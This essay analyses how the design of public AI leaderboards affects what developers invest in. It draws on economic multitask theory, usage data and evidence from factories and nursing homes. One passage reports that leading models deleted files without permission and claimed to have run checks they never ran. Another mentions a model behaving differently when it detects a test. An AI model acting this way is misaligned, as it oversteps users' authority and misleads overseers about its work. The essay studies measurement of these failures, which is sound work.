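# How the design of public AI leaderboards affects what developers invest in

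## What does a public leaderboard show, and what can its designer choose?

A public leaderboard is a regularly updated table that ranks AI models by score. Developers take these rankings seriously. According to Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, people use them to decide which model to buy, which laboratory to fund and which research methods look promising.

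A leaderboard designer's choices may affect what developers invest in, as well as how accurate the ranking is. A developer that gains from a higher rank has a reason to spend on whatever the score measures and less reason to spend on anything else, which currently includes much of what people mean by the safety of a model. Working out how strong this incentive is, and whether a different design would weaken it, takes both economic theory and evidence.

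### Kinds of leaderboard

Many leaderboards start from a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 software engineering tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of its leaderboard with 173 models, two of which shared first place at 79.2%, or 396 tasks. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, and they estimated that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the winning score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, typically by 0.8 points (four tasks), and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated luck.

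An arena replaces the marking rule with people's votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The best-known example is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. By 22 November 2026, its main text table ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Because votes come from ordinary use, they can reflect qualities that a fixed test struggles to capture, such as helpfulness, but they can reflect only what voters notice in the two answers.

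A composite index combines the results of several tests into one number. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes one called the Intelligence Index. The version on the front page of its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* in early September 2026 used ten tests, covering areas such as scientific programming, command-line work and very hard exam questions. The research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no later model has led it for even a third as long.

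Some safety ratings give each model a letter grade. The Alignment Index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models out of 100 on dimensions drawn partly from European law, averages the scores with equal weights and converts the result into a letter: A from 80, B from 65, C from 50 and D below that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a B for an overall score of 73, with 96 on one dimension and 51 on another.

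### From a vote to a rank

For its text ranking, Arena asks users to compare answers from two models. It favours pairs whose comparison should most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026). The user reads both answers without knowing which models wrote them, votes, and then sees the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official ranking.

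To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns each AI model a single hidden quality and supposes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the two qualities involved. If model A has quality a and model B has quality b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A computer searches for the set of qualities that makes the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Adding the same constant to every quality leaves the formula unchanged, so only the differences between qualities are meaningful, and top models score near 1,500 by convention.

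Arena began with Elo, the chess system, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. It later switched to a method that fits all the votes at once, ignores their order, and counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the platform, explains that the switch made sense because most AI models, unlike chess players, don't improve or decline once released, and because the platform had the complete record of votes.

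The published scores stretch the hidden qualities onto the usual 400-point scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest, included the table for 31 August to 6 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 1507 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came twelfth with 1489. With an 18-point gap, Claude Fable 5 would win about 52.6% of votes against Kimi K3, since 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 0.526.

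Second place had 1505, two points behind. With that gap, the leader would be expected to win 503 votes in a thousand, an advantage no user could notice. Arena still puts such gaps in its headlines. On 22 November, it described the leader on its text page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as "7 points above rank 2", and on the version of that page for software and IT work it gave the same model a one-point lead, 1549 to 1548 (Arena, 2026).

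| Gap in points | Where it occurred | Leader's expected share of votes | Direct votes needed to tell that share from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second, software and IT, 22 November | 50.1% | about 464,000 |
| 2 | First and second, all text, early September | 50.3% | about 116,000 |
| 7 | First and second, all text, 22 November | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 18 | First and twelfth, all text, early September | 52.6% | about 1,400 |
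| 25 | First and twentieth, all text, early September | 53.6% | about 740 |

The last column uses the ordinary 95% test for a proportion, which divides 0.98 by the proportion's distance from one half and squares the result. By comparison, any given pair of models on Arena has tens to hundreds of votes between them, according to Hays and colleagues. The Bradley-Terry fit is more precise than those direct votes alone would allow, because it also uses indirect evidence (A beat C, C beat B), but it cannot eliminate the noise. Small gaps are normal among the top models. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, found the leading models of four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026.

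Arena therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval around each score. Claude Fable 5 scored 1507, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, had just entered the table with 2,906 votes and an interval of plus or minus 11. Arena ranks models by score alone and allows no ties. Beside each rank it reports a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's interval. The best place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. In September, Kimi K3 ranked twelfth, but only four models had intervals entirely above its own, so it could have been fifth.

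### What the designer chooses

Economists use the term "information design" for an evaluator's choice of what to reveal, to whom and in how much detail, taking into account how people will respond. Leaderboard designers make this choice whether or not they think of it in those terms. Before that, they also choose what information to collect.

A leaderboard's designer first chooses what to measure, and small changes in definition can matter a lot. Arena runs a separate leaderboard for agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with tools. It ranks them by signals from users' working sessions, such as whether the user approved the result, instead of votes between two answers. One signal, steerability, used to record only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that a model that made more mistakes therefore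 had more chances to pass, while a model that was right the first time earned nothing. Arena changed the rule on 30 September 2026. Twelve days later it fixed a similar flaw in the signal for command-line errors, and many models changed rank.

The designer also decides how finely to report results. Fine disclosure means publishing exact scores, while coarse disclosure means publishing only grades, tiers, or pass/fail results. Many evaluators mix the two. For example, Arena publishes exact ranks and spreads, and EuroSafeAI publishes letters and numbers.

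The designer also chooses how to combine signals and which rating formula to use. For the first version of its agent leaderboard, Arena computed five signals separately and averaged them, which is itself a decision about how much each one matters. Michigan Engineering (2025) reported on a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, worked best when the numbers were uneven. LMArena has since added a reweighting step for models with fewer votes, and it can also adjust for the style of an answer.

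A ranking that averages over users can put a large minority's favourite model last. Suppose, as Haghtalab and colleagues do, that 60% of users rank six models from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry puts a first and f last. A user who tries only the top three will never try f, although it is the favourite of 40% of users. The same votes, and so the same ranking, could have come from a population in which everyone's favourite was among the top three. The ranking would therefore give a developer little reason to build a model like f, such as a very cautious one for people who care more about safety than creativity.

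The designer also chooses what to keep secret. A benchmark's owner can publish the questions or keep them as a private test set. Arena hides the models' names during voting but publishes its ranking code and some of its voting data, so outsiders can check the results and developers can study the code and data.

The designer also decides which submissions to accept. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames, often several variants at a time. If the developer decides to release a variant and it meets Arena's policy, its score enters the public table under its official name.

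Finally, a leaderboard needs funding. Arena sells evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks, and it reports that its annualized revenue reached $100 million within eight months (Arena, 2026).

### What effort can buy

All of these choices affect effort, meaning the money, computing power and staff time that a developer puts into improving one quality of a model. The headline score is the number or rank that a leaderboard shows first and that others quote. Effort can go into a quality that this score captures, such as correct code on a coding benchmark. It can also go into an unmeasured property, which matters to users or to society but does not enter the headline score. Finally, effort can raise the score without changing the model.

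Hays and colleagues give an example of the last case, in which a developer submits the same model to an arena twice under different names. Each copy collects its own votes, so their scores can differ by chance. The developer benefits from whichever copy ranks higher, while users gain nothing from the second one. The researchers prove that this helps the developer under certain conditions, chiefly that the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. In simulations calibrated to Arena data, some models gained substantially from one or a few copies.

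*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a formal model that illustrates the difference between scored and unscored qualities. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities. Its payoff is its average win rate against rivals, weighted by capability with weights that add up to one, minus the cost of its total investment. Spending on a capability with zero weight adds to the developer's costs but brings no return unless it also improves a weighted capability. The model leaves out developers' other motives, including law, reputation, customers who run their own tests, and conviction, so it shows only the direction in which the leaderboard pushes investment.

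Public leaderboards usually don't score three safety properties. The first is resistance to misuse, which means refusing to help with harmful projects even when the user is persistent or devious. The second is honesty, including admitting uncertainty or unfinished work. The third is staying within authorised tasks, which matters most for agents that can delete files or send messages. Someone comparing two answers about a holiday itinerary learns almost nothing about any of these properties.

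*Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a public leaderboard, covers 37 behaviours in six categories and is described there as an exception in a field that mostly measures capabilities. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios involving conflicting instructions, simulated tools and mounting pressure, and even the best had gaps in particular categories. Models that scored well in one category tended to score well in the others. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a single safety score would lose less information than one might fear, and the argument that safety is too hard to summarise in a headline score would be weaker.

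### The front pages in autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, the front page of Artificial Analysis highlighted intelligence, speed and cost per task but had no heading for safety. One of the ten tests in the site's index, AA-Omniscience, bears on honesty because it records how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, but readers can't see that result separately in the composite score.

Arena's pages on 22 November were more mixed. The text page opened with which model is best at everyday chat, named a leader, and recommended two alternatives at a tenth and a hundredth of the price. Its main table gave scores, costs and prices. However, the menu in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had an entry called Alignment, next to Overall, Work and Coding. Arena had launched the Alignment table on 8 October. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion (Arena's *Product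 Changelog*, 2026). The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, and Arena (2026) reported that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had never run. Since July, Arena has also offered a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account.

Two of the three properties now have public scores on the best-known leaderboard, in separate tables. The menu had no entry for resistance to misuse. The Coding Index combined task completion, praise versus complaints, steerability and command-line reliability. A buyer who looked only at that index would have seen Claude Fable 5.2 in first place by 107 points, but not how often it acted without permission.

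## Do leaderboard positions move customers, capital and developers' effort?

A leaderboard can steer developers' spending only if they gain something from a higher rank, such as customers, investors or the satisfaction of winning. People in the field often assume that a higher rank brings these benefits. Hays and colleagues, for example, cite only one source for each group when they claim that consumers, investors and technology companies trust arena rankings.

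The effect of leaderboard position is hard to test because good models tend to rank high. Customers would move to a better model anyway, so rank and sales would rise together even if nobody looked at leaderboards.

### Customers

Most of the public evidence on which models customers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single connection. It publishes how many tokens (the fragments of text that model developers charge for) each model handles.

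Raman and colleagues compared this usage, for 408 models between January 2025 and September 2026, with Arena's scores. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of observed tokens. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found Arena scores for only 213 of the models and counted the rest as outside the band. Those 213 accounted for 71% of the tokens. The band is wide, though. By Arena's formula, a model 150 points behind the leader loses about 70% of its votes against it, and in early September 2026 the top twenty models were all within 25 points of first place. The result is therefore good evidence that buyers mostly use fairly strong models, but little evidence about whether they prefer the model in third place to the one in ninth.

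Usage also became more spread out across models and developers. Raman and colleagues calculated an effective number of models, which equals four if four models have equal shares and falls towards one as a single model takes over. It rose 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, and the same measure for developers rose 2.7-fold. If everyone bought whichever model ranked first, most tokens would go to one model at a time.

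Some buyers pass over models with higher scores. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter usage around three model releases in early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on the coding benchmark Aider polyglot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude was used more. Part of the reason may be that Google at first limited how many requests developers could send to Gemini. Fradkin also suggests other possible reasons, including brand, better integration with coding tools, and qualities that benchmarks miss. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, it visibly took usage from the previous Sonnet but not from rival companies' models.

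In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found something similar using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Even so, their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the study quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. No single model dominated across uses. More firms tried several models, but most still concentrated their use on one.

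On the other hand, buyers leave older models remarkably fast. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed individual model versions on OpenRouter from week to week. They defined a frontier version as one in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. Once its first four weeks were over, the typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and it had about 4% of that share left after a year. The version itself doesn't get worse, and developers rarely change its price, so the cause must lie elsewhere. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. (The whole market grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version that was still on sale earned only 8% less in dollars.)

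Their model of demand gives a simple formula for this decline:

rate at which a version's share falls = buyers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability

The formula matched the average decline across twelve kinds of use. This is the best evidence that relative position matters commercially, but Zhang and colleagues defined position by capability, which they estimated from many benchmark results. They didn't test whether a published rank has its own effect. Buyers who ignored leaderboards and tried every new model themselves could produce the same pattern.

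The speed of the decline also varied by task. A frontier version's share of tokens halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Programmers may pay more attention to benchmarks than translators do, or new models may improve more at programming.

Research on prices shows how misleading a comparison across models can be. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate of the short-run response to price was much larger, at slightly more than 10% extra usage for a 10% cut. A likely explanation is that expensive models also tend to be better, which hides part of the effect of price. A simple comparison overstates the effect of rank, however, because high-ranked models also tend to be better.

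All of this evidence concerns buyers who can switch easily. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own app. Those customers may have less time to test models themselves and so may rely more on rankings, but they may also be slower to switch.

### Capital

The evidence on investors is much thinner. The paper with the most directly relevant title is Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Raman and colleagues cite it for the general point that leaderboards can influence how models are developed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* goes further and says that developers often rely on benchmark scores to make decisions about funding, research and resources. This is an informed assertion, but it comes without an estimate of how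 much money a better score brings in.

The nearest evidence from stock markets concerns AI use. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) found a premium in stock returns for exposure to seasoned users and long prompts, but none for exposure to casual or open-weight use. Investors therefore seem to distinguish between kinds of AI use, but this does not show that they reward a developer for moving up a leaderboard.

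Leaderboard positions could plausibly affect investment in developers indirectly, through revenue. Zhang and colleagues estimate that of every $100 developers put into new model versions, roughly $75 to $86 only replaces value that older versions have lost. Anyone financing such a company therefore has good reason to ask whether its next model will keep up, and a leaderboard is an easy place to look. But a serious investor can also ask for the company's sales figures, which would make the public rank less informative.

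### How competition could direct effort

We lack good evidence on customers and capital, but we can still ask how developers would behave if they cared about their results against rivals. In the formal model by Raman and colleagues, developers weigh their win rate against the cost of investment. They differ in their production functions, the rules by which investment turns into capability. For example, one company may have better data for coding, while another has more experience with creative writing.

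The simplest example has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities, such as coding and writing. If the first developer invests x in coding, it gets a coding ability of log(1 + x). The same investment in writing gives it a writing ability only a quarter as large. The second developer has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18 of the value of winning every vote.

In equilibrium, meaning that neither developer could do better by changing its own plan, the first puts one unit into coding and nothing into writing, while the second does the reverse. The first developer then wins two thirds of the coding votes and one third of the writing votes. Its return on a little more investment is the weight of the category, times the response of the win rate to ability, times the response of ability to investment:

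- for coding, ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18, exactly what the investment costs
- for writing, ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36, half of what it costs

So it has no reason to start on writing, even though it loses most of the votes there.

If both developers are instead equally good at both capabilities, with an ability of log(1 + x) in each, the same calculation gives an equilibrium in which each invests 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing, since ½ × ¼ × 1/2.25 = 1/18. They build identical models and spend two and a half times as much as the specialists did. Users get better models, but each developer still wins half of all votes, as it would have if neither had invested.

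Raman and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. Under certain conditions, including diminishing returns, developers with similar production functions end up with a similar mix of strengths, and those with sufficiently different costs end up with different mixes. But in another of their examples, two developers with very different production functions produce an almost identical mix, because the shared scoring rule makes the same mix worthwhile for both. The degree of similarity between models therefore doesn't prove whether there is leaderboard pressure.

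Competition may not settle if the evaluator is so sensitive that a tiny lead wins nearly every comparison, because each developer then wants to move just ahead of the other. In one of the paper's examples, no stable pair of investments exists.

The researchers also argue that, with diminishing returns, a developer that is behind in a category can often improve there with fewer resources than the leader can. If developers direct enough of their improvement towards the categories where they lag, the gaps eventually disappear. Whether real developers do this is an empirical question.

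### What happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues collected Arena scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories that Arena had reported throughout that period, such as coding, maths, creative writing and instruction following.

They first looked at whether developers' strengths had become alike. For each developer's best model, they removed its overall strength and the general difficulty of each category, which left a profile of relative strengths and weaknesses. Across all pairs of developers, these profiles were barely more alike than randomly shuffled ones. Some strengths and weaknesses lasted, with 29 of 104 developer-category combinations staying above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, consistently did better than expected at creative writing. Specialisation increased at first and then declined,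 which is some sign that developers are becoming more alike, but they are far from uniform.

The most direct evidence on effort comes from 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, the researchers compared the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement. They adjusted for the developer's usual progress in that category and for anything affecting the whole category that quarter. A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement (95% confidence interval roughly 2.5 to 7.1). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

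Noise alone could produce this pattern, because the old model's score is used to calculate both its gap to the leader and its successor's improvement. If chance variation in the votes makes an old model look 10 points worse at coding than it is, both figures will be 10 points too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the sampling error that Arena reports, and the estimate fell only slightly, from 4.9 to 4.8.

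To measure the problem directly, they also split 116,257 Arena votes at random into two halves and calculated every model's score from each half. The models were the same in both halves, so any "improvement" from one half to the other was noise. Over 20 such splits, each additional 10 points of gap went with about 1 point of false improvement. These votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but the effect would have to be far larger to explain the main result.

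| Version of the analysis | Extra improvement for a gap 10 points larger |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.8 |
| Gap to the second-best rival instead of the best | 4.9 |
| Releases in 2025 only | 4.6 |
| Releases in 2026 only | 8.5 |
| Two halves of the releases, separately | 5.0 and 3.3 |
| Comparing categories within the same release | 9.5 |
| False improvement from noise in the votes | 1.0 |

These checks deal well with luck in the voting, but not with chance variation in the models themselves. A developer's new model may be weaker than usual at maths because of some quirk of its training data, and the next model will probably return to normal even if nobody at the company has looked at Arena. If strengths varied at random around each developer's usual profile, a gap 10 points larger would go with about 10 points more improvement, which is close to the 9.5 in the table. Splitting the votes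 can't detect this kind of variation, because the quirk is a real feature of the old model and appears in both halves.

Another result makes me-too competition seem a less likely explanation. If developers were responding to their distance from the leader, a stronger rival should lead them to improve more, just as their own weakness does. Raman and colleagues separated the two effects and found no evidence that stronger rivals had this effect. After controlling for the old model's score, a rival that scored 10 points higher was associated with a new model that scored 0.8 points lower, an estimate indistinguishable from zero. Developers seem to fix their own weak spots, which they could find with internal tests.

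The field as a whole also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th shrank by 61% and 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't only due to the same companies releasing more models. Competition for rank could have caused this, but so could published research or staff moving between companies. Raman and colleagues say their results don't establish that evaluation caused the convergence, and that the cause is especially hard to identify because competition and model development evolve together.

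### Separating rank from quality

Testing whether rank still predicts sales when quality is held statistically constant requires a very good measure of quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that benchmarks provide one. Zhu estimated how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for quality, then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, where test questions may have leaked into training data. The order of the models hardly changed (the two rankings agreed at 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the measured quality gaps between models changed enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, which is large next to the original estimate of a fall of 0.73 log points, or about 52%, a year. A study that relied on the wrong gaps could easily mistake quality differences it had failed to adjust for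 as an effect of rank.

A better approach is to find cases where rank changed and quality didn't, some of which arise by chance. Hays and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical copies of a model landed several places apart on Arena, though their confidence intervals overlapped. Among models on sale, the closest equivalent is a near-tie, such as a two-point gap between first and second place, where the order is largely chance. A researcher could collect many near-ties and check whether the narrow winners gained more usage than the narrow losers. The model in first place on the main table doesn't change often enough to give a large sample, so the study would probably also need the category tables, which fewer buyers read.

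Changes in a leaderboard's rules offer a more promising test. For example, Arena's correction to its agent leaderboard on 12 October 2026 changed many ranks while the models stayed the same. With daily usage data, one could compare the models that rose with those that fell, before and after that date. The comparison would be convincing only if the two groups had similar usage trends beforehand, prices stayed the same and no major release affected one group more than the other. That last condition is hard to meet in a market where a frontier version loses around 7% of its revenue share every week anyway. Buyers would also have to notice the new ranks. If they didn't, finding no effect would be weak evidence about the influence of Arena's better-known text ranking.

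Researchers could use the same dates to study the share prices of listed developers, but many of these companies have other large businesses, so the effect of moving a few places on one leaderboard might be too small to detect.

Effort would take longer to study, because developers need months to respond. A researcher would have to check whether the models they released after a rule change improved more on the qualities that had gained weight than on the others. The improvement should also appear on a separate test that the developers weren't trying to win, since otherwise they might only have learned to score better. Internal budgets would be more direct evidence than any score, but developers keep these largely private. Zhang and colleagues note that none discloses even how it splits its development spending between the current version and capability it can carry over to the next.

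## When does scoring one quality reduce effort on another?

When a developer puts more effort into its headline score, its safety work may shrink, stay the same, or grow. According to a theory economists first developed for employees in the early 1990s, the outcome depends largely on whether doing more of one kind of work makes the other kind harder or easier.

### The multitask model

Economists used to model an employer (the "principal") who pays a worker (the "agent") for a single task. In these models, a bigger bonus gets more work done. Its main drawback is that it makes the worker's income riskier, because measured output depends partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept it.

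*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the test instead.

In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task. This effort benefits the principal and produces noisy measures of performance. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a commission on each measure. The burden of effort on the agent depends on all the tasks together. A commission therefore affects both how much the agent works and how the agent divides attention between tasks.

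An employer can't pay a commission on tasks that have no usable measure, but a worker may do some of them anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and that someone on a fixed wage will divide this work among tasks as the employer prefers.

Suppose a home renovation contractor divides time between finishing punctually and attending to details, and the homeowner can measure only punctuality. An hour of either takes the same effort, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor ignores the details. The best contract of this type then has no punctuality bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With any such bonus, an hour spent on punctuality would pay more than an hour spent on details, so the contractor would spend every hour on punctuality.

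An AI developer is in a similar position to the contractor, except that its "commission" comes from customers and investors rather than from the leaderboard. No single party sets how much they pay for a better score.

### An example with two kinds of effort

Suppose a developer puts effort a1 into its headline score and effort a2 into safety. Each unit of a1 brings a reward v. Each unit of a2 brings a reward s from other sources, such as the law, reputation and the developer's own convictions. The total cost is

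½(a1² + a2² + 2g·a1·a2)

where g is a number between −1 and 1. If g is positive, each unit of headline work makes the next unit of safety work more expensive. If g is negative, it makes safety work cheaper.

The developer chooses a1 and a2 to maximise v·a1 + s·a2 minus this cost. It keeps adding each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

v = a1 + g·a2

s = a2 + g·a1

The first equation gives a1 = v − g·a2. Substituting this into the second gives s = a2 + g·v − g²·a2, and so

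a2 = (s − g·v) / (1 − g²)

The same steps give a1 = (v − g·s) / (1 − g²). The table shows the results when s stays at 0.6 and the reward for the headline score rises from 0.4 to 1.0.

| g | Reward for headline score (v) | Headline effort (a1) | Safety effort (a2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
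| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

When g is 0.5, the rise in v reduces safety effort by three quarters, even though the reward for safety hasn't changed and total effort rises from 0.67 to 1.07. So a developer can care about safety as much as before and still do less safety work. If v reached 1.2, the developer would do no safety work. When g is −0.5, the same rise in v increases safety effort by more than a third.

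These numbers are only illustrative. The hard question is which sign g has in a real laboratory.

### Why the two kinds of work might compete or help each other

Without access to developers' budgets, outsiders have to argue about g mostly from how the work is done.

One reason to expect qualities to compete for effort is that staff time is limited. Few people know how to train a large model, and someone who spends the spring improving its coding can't spend those months testing whether it will help a persistent user commit a crime. Computing power is also limited in the short run, so a training run for a better maths score may use chips that a safety team wanted for its experiments.

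Release dates may matter most, because an extra month of safety testing gives rivals another month to release something better. Zhang and colleagues found a rapid loss of revenue share, which suggests that such a delay is expensive. A developer with more to gain from a high rank loses more by waiting.

Competition for staff and chips should be weaker over longer periods, because a developer with access to capital can hire people and rent more computing power. g could therefore be positive in the weeks before a launch and negative over several years.

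However, some work improves both safety and the headline score. A model that follows instructions closely does better on many tests and is more likely to stay within the tasks a user has authorised. A model that reliably checks its own work gets more answers right and has fewer failures to hide. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) allows for such overlap in a version of the multitask model for AI benchmarks, and uses that model to derive the best weights for test questions.

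The sign of g probably differs between safety properties. Honesty about unfinished work has a lot in common with reliability. Resistance to misuse has less, and a refusal may also cost the model a vote or a test point. If each unit of safety work takes h off the headline score, the formula becomes

a2 = (s − (g + h)·v) / (1 − g²)

Safety effort can then fall as v rises even if the two kinds of work don't compete for any resources.

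### What evidence would settle the sign

Comparing the scores of finished models isn't enough to tell whether scoring one quality reduces effort on another. In the example, a developer whose costs are half as high does twice as much of both kinds of work. Developers with better headline scores would therefore tend to have safer models, even if g were 0.5 for all of them.

An experiment on training would be more informative. A researcher could take two copies of a model, train one further on headline tasks, and measure how much safety training each needs to reach the same standard. If the copy with the extra training needs more, g is positive for that property. This experiment would miss competition for staff and release dates. Studying that would require a company's own records, to check whether it diverted safety staff and computing power whenever it tried to raise a benchmark score.

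Outsiders could again use changes in a leaderboard's rules. If a change made some capability more rewarding, and the developers with the most to gain then fell behind the others on an independent safety test, this would suggest that g + h is positive. A new safety law or a public scandal in the same months could spoil the comparison by changing s.

### Measuring more or rewarding less

The two main remedies in the theory are to measure the neglected task or to weaken the reward for the measured one. To compare them, suppose that g is 0.5 and that a unit of either kind of work is worth 1 to society. The developer receives the full value of its headline work (v = 1) but only part of the value of its safety work (s = 0.6). It chooses 0.93 units of headline effort and 0.13 of safety effort. Society would be best off with 0.67 of each.

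An accurate safety score that raised s to 1 would produce exactly that result. If nobody can measure safety, the next best option is to change v. Adapting Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula to this example gives the best value as

v = (1 − g·(1 − s)) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))

where r is the developer's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of noise in the headline score. Without noise, the best v is 0.8. Safety effort then doubles to 0.27 and headline effort falls to 0.67. Counting the value of all the work minus its cost, this achieves only a quarter of the improvement that an accurate safety score would bring. With a noisy score, the best reward is lower still.

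If g is −0.5 and there is no noise, the best v is 1.2, so weakening the reward for the headline score would be a mistake. Anyone who wants to reduce the influence of leaderboards to improve safety therefore needs some evidence that the two kinds of work compete.

Measuring safety has drawbacks too. A noisy measure makes the developer's reward depend on luck. Developers may also raise their scores without improving safety, especially if they supply the data. Nursing homes in the United States report much of the data behind their own public ratings. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* cites two national studies that checked these reports against insurance claims. Among long-stay residents who went to hospital, homes had reported only 57.5% of falls with major injuries and 59.7% of pressure ulcers.

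Inspections avoid relying on self-reporting, but their effect may be brief. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that nursing homes responded strongly to a central inspection, but nearly all the responses dropped off as soon as it ended. The inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better. Nursing home staff can reduce their effort after an inspection, but a released AI model will perform the same after a test unless the developer replaces it or it behaves differently when it detects a test.

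Adding a safety score could also reduce effort on safety qualities that the leaderboard doesn't score. If a leaderboard started scoring honesty, for example, developers might take staff away from work on resistance to misuse.

Weakening the reward for the headline score means users get less of the ability that score measures. It's also hard for one leaderboard to do, because buyers who want exact rankings can look at another. A leaderboard can at least stop rewarding some differences in score by not showing them. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) proves that hiding differences at the top or bottom of the range can be best when some effort makes performance look better without improving it.

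Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A laboratory can do this by setting up a separate safety team. That protects the team's time, but the team still needs computing power and may want to delay a release. If the managers who decide on computing power and release dates are judged by the headline score, the two kinds of work will still compete.

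### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

The most direct test of the theory is an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, reported by Hong, Hossain and colleagues in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. A bonus for each item produced led workers to make more items, but quality, which earned no bonus, fell. This is causal evidence that rewarding one task can reduce effort on another. The effect may be weaker for companies, which can hire more people, than for factory workers, whose hours are limited.

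Nursing homes are a closer comparison to AI developers because they are organisations and their incentive came from published scores. In 2002, the US government began publishing scores for selected aspects of care under its Nursing Home Quality Initiative. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that demand became sensitive to the scores, and that reported scores improved while unreported aspects of quality got worse. She found no evidence that homes had cut spending on staff and other inputs, so she interprets the change as a shift of effort from unreported to reported aspects of care.

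The policy began in six pilot states in April 2002 and reached the rest of the country in November. In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu used this gap to study 5,434 homes inspected between January and September. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of quality and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Lu compared homes inspected before and after April in the pilot states, then subtracted the same before-and-after change in the other states.

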